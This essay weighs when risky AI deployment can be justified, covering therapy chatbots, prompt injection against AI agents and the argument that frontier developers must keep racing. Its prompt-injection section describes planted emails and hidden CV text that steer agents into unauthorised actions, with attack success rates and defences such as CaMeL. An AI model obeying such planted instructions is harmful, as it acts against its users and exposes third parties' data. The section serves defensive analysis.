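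**Compared with a therapist**, the case for chatbots is weaker. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a professional, but the trial had no group with a human therapist. In another trial published in 2025, Liana Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukraine to a chatbot called Friend or to three hour-long sessions a week with a therapist. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist. Few people get three sessions a week, so the gap might be smaller with ordinary therapy. Even so, other people's lack of access to a therapist is no reason for someone who has access to accept a chatbot instead.

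The maker of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can't justify it with results from Therabot, a purpose-built tool, because the two differ in training and purpose. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media reached that verdict after the chatbot failed in five key areas of its tests. If a tested tool is available at a similar price, people's lack of a therapist is a reason to offer them that tool rather than a general chatbot.

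The right baseline is what users would actually do if the chatbot closed, which is usually a mixture. With invented figures for 100 people, the options might look like this:

| Option | Improve | Get worse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| General chatbot | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Purpose-built tool | 28 | 3 | 25 |
| Therapist | 40 | 3 | 37 |

If the general chatbot closed and 10 of its 100 users found a therapist, 20 used the purpose-built tool and 70 got nothing, the net improvement would be about 14, so keeping it open would be better. If instead 20 found a therapist and 30 used the tool, the net improvement would be about 19, and closing it would be slightly better. These totals count one person's improvement as cancelling another's decline, which makes the chatbot look better than it should if getting worse can mean suicide.

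The share of users without an alternative can also change. A person who confides in a chatbot every evening may stop looking for a therapist, and then truthfully say that they have nobody else. The lack of a therapist also doesn't excuse leaving out a safeguard that has little downside for users. OpenAI tested a feature that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without it, so adding it apparently has very little downside for them.

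Illinois used care from a therapist as the standard of comparison for AI therapy. A state law that took effect in August 2025 forbids companies to offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may still use AI for administration and some supporting tasks. The law protects people who could see a therapist but might otherwise choose a chatbot, but it does nothing for those who can't get an appointment.

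The law also applies more clearly to a product sold as therapy than to a general chatbot that people confide in. Some residents may therefore lose access to a tool like Therabot and use ChatGPT instead, which is less tested. The law would suit those residents better if it made an exception for tools that have succeeded in a controlled trial, limited to people on a waiting list and with a clinician checking the conversations. If therapists became easy to find, the state would have to drop the waiting-list condition, because the tool would then have to do better than a therapist.

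## AI agents with a security flaw that has no known fix

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages can mistake text in them for instructions. Attackers exploit this by planting commands where an agent will find them, a technique called *prompt injection*. Nobody has a complete fix, so the third premise, that no safer substitute is available, looks unusually strong here. A company that wants an agent to work through its inbox can't buy one that is certain to ignore commands planted in an email.

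### Instructions and data in one stream

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains prompt injection by comparing it with an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. On a badly built website, an attacker can type SQL commands into an ordinary field, such as a box for a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats it as one.

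A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favour the user's instructions, or put markers around the email to show that it is data, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the email. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in one telling the model to approve the application. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

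OpenAI took a similar view two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type on websites as its user would. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams that target people and doubted that anyone would ever fully "solve" it. In one of its tests, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) wrote that OpenAI's admission raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

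Neither statement proves that a fix is impossible. But OpenAI's doubts deserve some weight, because the company sells agents and had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

David C advises developers to design agents on the assumption that the flaw will remain. They should assume that an attacker might be able to use every tool the agent has, limit what those tools can do, and monitor for failed attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

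### Attack rates in 2026

Developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. The figures below come from developers' system cards. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6 Sol's automated test, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Claude Opus 5. The rest come directly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI systems.

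| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, average | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
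| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, with safeguards | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

In the results for Opus 4.6, the risk depended heavily on how the model was used. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface it failed more often than not when the attacker could keep trying. The Gray Swan results for Claude and GPT-6 may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

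Even a 0.21% chance of hijacking an agent can matter, because sending an email costs almost nothing. At that rate, an attacker who reached 100,000 agents would hijack about 210. The real number could be much lower or higher, because these percentages don't give the probability of a breach in ordinary use, as TechRepublic notes about the GPT-5.6 results.

The zero for Opus 5 is encouraging, and The Decoder's headline suggests that the problem in browsers may be over, but a zero can also mean that the test has become too easy. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on selected cases from an existing benchmark, and no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. On new cases generated for the study, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model. A developer can therefore block every attack it knows about without fixing the flaw.

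Outsiders can't make even these limited comparisons for every developer. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several leading models after Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May, it found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3.x.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

"There is no fix" is a claim about the model, but the third premise is about the job the model is given. If the boiler firm wants an agent to read customers' emails and book repairs, it needs a way to book repairs that does little damage when somebody fools the model, rather than a model that nobody can fool.

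David C relays a rule from a discussion between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may request a visit but may not download the customer list, so an agent reading the customer's email shouldn't be able to download it either. Someone who hijacked this agent could book a false visit but couldn't steal the customers' addresses.

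Atlas applies a similar idea. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. The agent can still compare the prices of boiler parts, but it can't order them through the firm's account.

The firm could also make the agent ask before it acts. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests measured some of the same harms that prompt injection can cause, though they didn't test prompt injection itself. Instructions on when to seek approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%.

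Confirmation is weaker if the model has to trigger it, because an attacker who controls the agent might make it skip that step. The firm would be safer if ordinary software blocked every refund until an employee approved it. Even then, an employee who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

The firm could also build the agent so that an email can't determine which actions it takes. The best-known design for this is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describe how it works. Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the address in Mrs Shah's latest email, book her a repair and send her a confirmation.

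1. A planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address, books the visit and confirms it to Mrs Shah.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a second model, the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model has no tools. It reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
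4. The interpreter attaches labels to the address that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before using any tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. A policy might forbid sending a customer's details to anyone who isn't authorised to see them.

If the email contains a hidden command to forward the customer list, the command never reaches the planning model, and the quarantined model can't forward anything. The program has no step that sends the list, and the email can't add one. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

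The email could still contain a false address, and the engineer would drive to the wrong house. CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions in advance, but it can't make the information true, so the policies have to limit what an attacker can do with false information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model with the policies off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

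#### What the protection costs

Estimates of how many tasks an agent fails because of such a defense vary widely. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If the boiler firm lost only seven tasks in a hundred, it would have little excuse for leaving the agent undefended.

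The loss was much larger in later tests. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's own system, the agent completed 59 tasks, though the system didn't block every attack. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, a lighter defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks.

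Some of this loss may come from the set-up. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions and tested five models on a benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve, though the boiler firm would have to measure it on its own bookings.

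Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection has a gap when agents give work to one another. One agent can treat a web page as untrusted but then include part of it in an instruction to a second agent, which treats the whole instruction as trusted. In their tests, applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Passing outside text between agents through a separate channel cut it to zero.

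Some tasks don't fit the design. "Read this email and do whatever it asks" requires the agent to take its actions from the email, which CaMeL prevents. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have a similar difficulty, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still disguise something on the screen and steer the agent down the wrong branch.

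So the third premise is false for booking repairs, where the firm knows the steps in advance. It is closer to true for an agent that must follow instructions it finds as it works. The case for giving such an agent wide access has to be based on its benefits.

### The case for deploying it anyway

Those benefits could be large. An agent with access to someone's accounts can work directly in their email and documents. A person who struggles with websites might gain more from this than an office worker who saves ten minutes. Employers also hire people even though people can fall for scams.

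A developer can also put several safeguards around the model. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and found that improved safeguards cut its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Some attacks still succeeded, but the agent is much safer with those safeguards.

Part of OpenAI's argument is that when it sees a new kind of attack on Atlas, it can imitate the attack, train the agent against it and send every user the improved version. Learning from use is a good reason for some deployment, but it doesn't establish how much. At least some of the learning doesn't require exposing the public, since OpenAI's automated attacker found the attacks that prompted the December update before the company had seen real attackers use them. SQL injection is also a discouraging precedent because, according to David C, websites adopted SQL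 long before most of them had dealt with the flaw, and practice improved after a decade of breaches.

An OECD monitor's December 2025 entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), classed the Atlas flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported a specific harm. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, although a person whose data an agent has leaked may never find out how it happened.

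The main objection is that the agent also puts at risk the people whose data it handles. Mrs Shah emailed the boiler firm because her heating had failed, and she didn't choose to have an agent read her message. OpenAI advises users to limit logged-in access, check confirmation requests and give narrow instructions, but she can't do any of these. She also gains little if the agent only saves the firm some office work. The firm can reply that its employees could leak her address too, and that customers don't choose them either. That reply works only if the agent adds little to the existing risk, which the firm would have to show.

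### Justifying a narrower use

Suppose the boiler firm can choose between two agents. One has full access to email, customer records and refunds, and saves 100 hours of work a month. The other can only read emails, propose bookings and reply to the customer who wrote, and saves 70. Each agent has a 10% chance each month of being successfully attacked. A successful attack does harm equivalent to 500 hours of work if the agent has full access, and 20 hours if it has limited access.

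The full agent has an expected net benefit of 50 hours (100 − 50), and the limited one has 68 (70 − 2). Both are better than no agent, and neither has a known fix for prompt injection. But the full agent's extra access saves only 30 more hours and adds 48 hours of expected harm. The lack of a fix is a reason to accept the limited agent's remaining risk, but it doesn't justify the extra access.

If *p* is the monthly chance of a successful attack, full access is better when:

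100 − 500*p* > 70 − 20*p*

This holds when *p* is below 6.25%. The firm could therefore reasonably widen the agent's access as models improve, without waiting for a complete fix. It would need to estimate *p* for its own agent, because it can't get *p* from a developer's test results.

The firm may reach a different answer if most of the harm falls on its customers. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, full access appears to be worth 95 hours and limited access 69.8, so it will choose full access even though the total result is worse. An outside rule on what such agents may do would be most useful in this situation.

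For some uses, no limited version of an agent is worth having. Suppose the firm wanted an agent to change the safety settings on customers' boilers in response to emails. The agent couldn't do the job without control of the settings, but that control could let a stranger's email cause an explosion, so the firm should give the job to an engineer.

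## The claim that competitors would continue anyway

Companies that build the most advanced AI models argue much as the boiler firm did when it said its customers would just turn to a rival. They accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but say that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would carry on and the danger would remain. People would be safer if every developer slowed down or built something else, but no single company can bring that about.

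### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Other developers would continue.
2. They would be less safe than the company that stopped.
3. By staying at the frontier, the company lowers the risk from the others.
4. Its own contribution to the race is small.

Let *r* be the yearly risk of catastrophe from the company's own models. If it left, rivals would take over its customers and staff, which would add a risk *d*. While it stays, its safety research and example lower the rivals' risk by *s*, but competition from it makes them hurry, which adds *a*. Staying is safer than leaving when:

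*d* + *s* > *r* + *a*

Suppose *r* is 3 in a thousand, *d* and *s* are each 2, and *a* is 0.5. The left side is 4 and the right side is 3.5, so staying is slightly safer. If *a* is 1.5 instead, the right side is 4.5 and leaving is safer. The answer can therefore depend on how much one company hurries the others, which is very hard to measure.

The inequality also compares only two options. A company could stay in the field and move more slowly, which would lower *r* and *a* and might preserve most of *s*.

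### How the argument entered company policy

Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risk used to be unconditional. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as implicitly requiring Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

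Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for, so Anthropic based the change on a forecast about its rivals.

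In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even state-backed attackers couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development, but doesn't guarantee that such AI will be safe.

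Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July, without restoring the pledge. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the competition argument describes. Anthropic clarified in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

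OpenAI had adopted a narrower version in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. The update allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In a later document about its legal obligations, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

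OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something, so it depends less on prediction than Anthropic's change did. But a rule that ties one company's safeguards to a rival's gives the least careful company influence over everybody's standards. The condition about overall risk limits that influence only if "overall" covers every company's actions, including those of others that make the same adjustment.

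### When every company counts only what it adds

Version 3.4 defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Every company in a field could correctly make this argument even if the field's total risk were intolerable.

Suppose five companies each have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is the chance that at least one does, and each company's marginal risk is the fall in that total if it alone left:

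| Each company's own chance | Total for five companies | Marginal risk of one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |

In the last row, each company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points to the total risk, because the other four already make a catastrophe very likely. In the middle row, the five marginal risks add up to 41 of the total 67 points, so if each company accepted responsibility only for its marginal risk, 26 points would be unaccounted for. If all five used the same flawed method and would fail together, each one's marginal risk would be zero.

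The marginal figure is still useful to a company deciding whether to leave. In the middle row, its departure would reduce the total risk only from 67.2% to 59.0%, and losing its safety research might cancel that gain. But a government that can bind all five companies should consider the total risk of 67.2%, so the claim that competitors would continue anyway is a poor objection to a law that applies to all of them.

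Nuclear engineers used a fixed risk limit even during an arms race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year, based on risks that people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers instead cite a race with China to justify risk tolerances they have chosen themselves.

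Their paper is mainly about military AI. The comparison is also imperfect, because closing a reactor removes the risk to the people living beside it, while closing one AI company leaves everyone exposed to the risk from the others. But a limit like Starr's could apply to the total risk that all AI developers impose on a person.

Anthropic's policy partly answers this objection. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify continuing, it must also explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits continuing brings, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the argument easier to examine, but they don't limit the total risk.

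### A prediction that helps make itself true

A company that expects its rivals to continue will probably continue too, and its rivals will then have more reason to expect it.

Suppose two developers each value slowing down together at 4, racing together at 2, racing while the other slows at 3, and slowing while the other races at 0. If a developer thinks the other will slow with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better when *q* is above two-thirds. The two developers will race if both put *q* at 50% and slow if both put it at 80%. In either case, the outcome will appear to support their forecasts.

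However, if racing while the other developer slows is worth 5, racing is better at every value of *q*. Trust doesn't help then, and the developers need an enforceable rule.

The leading companies' public statements fit the first case better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), OpenAI's leaders argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being disadvantaged. A company might say this while hoping only its rivals slow down, so its conduct is better evidence than its statements.

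That conduct is mildly encouraging. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and both companies have restricted their models' internet access without a joint agreement. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

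A company can therefore slow down alone for a while without collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The same blog notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The delay is weak evidence about how a company would fare if it stopped selling new models or fell a year behind.

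### Whether competition is the real reason

Anthropic's case for continuing rests on more than competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

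In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If the answer is yes, competition is the main obstacle, and an agreement would remove it. If the answer is no, Anthropic would want to continue even if its rivals stopped, and it has to defend the technology's benefits and safety directly.

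OpenAI's Sam Altman describes continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative" in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A company that holds this view can still support a slower pace, but it can't cite its rivals as the reason it is building AI at all.

### Judging one's own rivals

The second premise requires a company to compare itself with competitors whose work it can't see. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor-related commitments apply. Also, if five companies each believe they are safer than the other four, at least four of them must be wrong.

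The company judging whether competitors would continue also gains if the answer is yes. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before it announced the delay. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. This extra check is useful, but relying on marginal risk doesn't by itself trigger a review by outsiders. It probably should, because the company's view of its rivals matters most in those decisions.

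Outsiders have trouble checking even a simple delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see training begin. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The delay is therefore probably real, but the disclosure doesn't show that it is long enough.

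Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could supply better evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, and WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This matters for the fourth premise because a company that has doubled its pace will find it harder to say that it contributes little to the race. The blogger thezvi reports that the laboratories haven't yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

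### What safety work would lose

The best reply to these objections is that leaving would weaken safety research, some of which needs a developer's own systems. For example, Anthropic's study of reward hacking used real tasks from the company's training process, so an outside laboratory couldn't have run the same experiment without Anthropic's help.

Amodei also argues that a careful company improves its rivals. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his account of his own company's recruiting, but other evidence also supports the argument. After Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise.

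Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks the influence he calls a "Race to the Top" is strongest from first place but still works to some extent from behind. This makes the third premise a better argument for staying close to the frontier than for leading it. A company six months behind the leader could still study capable models, hire researchers and publish its methods, while putting less pressure on its rivals. It would lose some influence and revenue, and anyone arguing for leading needs to show that this loss outweighs the benefit of reduced pressure. Even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate in thezvi's view, so he considers the trade a poor one anyway.

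### Slowing down together

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry on the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His November essay outlines legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. It would also set speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.

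One of those limits shows how much an agreement might change. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, except for safety work. According to Tech Trenches, it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its American competitors must do the same.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit as confidence in safety grows. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. A shared measure would help companies check one another, but perplexity misses some of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on its own without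 making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, which would have to measure what perplexity misses.

Governments have so far done less than either company proposes. Amodei welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting incidents and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Self-policing and a hotline may build trust, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

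An American law would not stop Chinese competitors from continuing. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most. If each laboratory produced two new generations of models a year, and each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, American developers would lose four to six months a year. The lead would then last between one and three years if Chinese developers kept their present speed. The real loss would probably be smaller, since laboratories could do other research while they waited, and Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down. Even on the pessimistic figures, there would be at least a year to negotiate, so Chinese competition is a weak reason to reject the first such delay.

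### Building a different kind of AI

Developers could also reduce the hazard by building systems that don't pursue goals. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities. An agent asked to reduce a factory's energy use might change the machines' settings, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how much energy each change would save and leave the decision to a person.

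A system that ranks theories and estimates probabilities could do much of the work of finding promising drug candidates, but it would be a poor replacement for an agent that handles a company's accounts overnight. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail, which would make it a mitigation rather than a substitute for the agent. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

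The 2025 paper set out a design and a research plan but reported no test results from a finished system. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop the idea. The proposal shows that another line of research is open, but it can't establish that a Scientist AI would be as capable as an agent or stay safe as it grew. A useful experiment would give both systems the same scientific problems and equal computing power, then measure how often each was right and how often each was confidently wrong.

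Even a successful Scientist AI could become an agent if someone repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve a goal and connected its answers to software that carries them out. A company that sold only the safer version could also lose customers to companies selling agents. The design protects the public much more if other developers adopt it or a rule restricts the alternatives.

### What one company owes towards a joint solution

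A company that continues because nobody has organised a slowdown benefits from the lack of one, so it has a reason not to try very hard to arrange one. Applicants under REACH have a similar incentive, and a similar remedy could work. The company could record the terms it offered to rivals and governments and how they replied, such as "We offered to wait 60 days if these four companies did, and two refused". Competition law may restrict direct agreements between rivals to slow down, in which case the company could make its offer through a government.

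The offer also has to be realistic for others to accept. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every competitor with highly capable models. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it. It would be more useful for Anthropic to promise a short delay if two competitors joined and a longer one if all four did, so that one careless company couldn't release everyone else from their commitments.

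EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. The framework would be more persuasive if Anthropic specified how long it would wait, which competitors would have to join, and who would check compliance.

A company that relies on the competition argument should also be willing to make some sacrifice before anyone else does, especially if it helped to start the race. In the example with two developers, a rival that puts *q* at 60% will race and one that puts it at 70% will slow. A visible delay that raised the rival's estimate by those ten points would achieve far more than the delay alone, because the rival would slow too. If the premises are true, though, the company needn't sacrifice so much that it can no longer do the safety work it gives as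 its reason for staying. It should therefore say in advance how much of its revenue, computing power and lead that work needs, because the argument doesn't justify keeping the rest.

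## Moral limits on imposing a risk for want of an alternative

Even if all the premises are true, it may still be wrong to continue. In one hypothetical case, a doctor gives a cancer patient a drug that kills one in 20 of the people who take it, because nothing else works and the cancer would almost certainly kill her. In another, a factory makes a medicine that saves ten people a year, all of them far away. The factory's fumes kill about one of its 2,000 neighbours a year, because nobody has invented a cleaner way to make the medicine. Each practice has a known hazard and a worthwhile function, neither has a substitute, and stopping either would cause more deaths than it prevented. Yet many people would object to the factory's conduct and few to the doctor's.

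One difference is consent. The patient agreed after her doctor explained the danger, but nobody asked the neighbours. The patient also receives the benefit herself, while the neighbours bear a risk that benefits strangers. And she can stop taking the drug at any time, whereas a neighbour would have to sell their house to escape the fumes.

That residents could move away is a weak defence of the factory. *Imposed Risk Controversies* points out that saying the existing residents "accepted" the risk presumes a choice they never made. Someone who moves in later knowing about the hazard is in a different position, but the article asks why the previous owner couldn't pass on whatever rights he had against the factory. The newcomer may also have paid less for the house because of the fumes, in which case the seller bore the loss.

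AI has cases of both kinds. An adult who asks a chatbot for tax advice, knowing that it makes mistakes, is in much the same position as the patient. If a customer of the boiler firm follows bad advice about gas, the family in the flat upstairs is like the factory's neighbours. A risk that advanced AI poses to everybody is even harder to escape, because nobody can move away from it.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) suggests sorting the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it, or decide on it. One person can have several of these roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. A patient who chooses a risky treatment has all three. A developer that decides on a training run and profits from it while strangers bear the risk is an obvious candidate for a problematic combination.

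### Hansson's criterion

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had earlier proposed a general rule for such cases. His *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to have other people expose you to a risk of harm. Because every driver slightly raises the risk to everybody else in town, the right can't be absolute, and the difficulty is deciding what overrides it.

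Hansson reaches his answer by revising a series of simpler rules. A rule that nobody may expose a person to a risk without a greater benefit to her would forbid most driving, since she gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Allowing people to exchange the same risk would permit driving, because she may drive too, but it wouldn't cover someone who lives beside one factory and uses the products of another. Hansson therefore lets people exchange different risks through a social system that benefits each of them. That rule would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, so he adds a requirement of fairness. In the final version, a person's exposure must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

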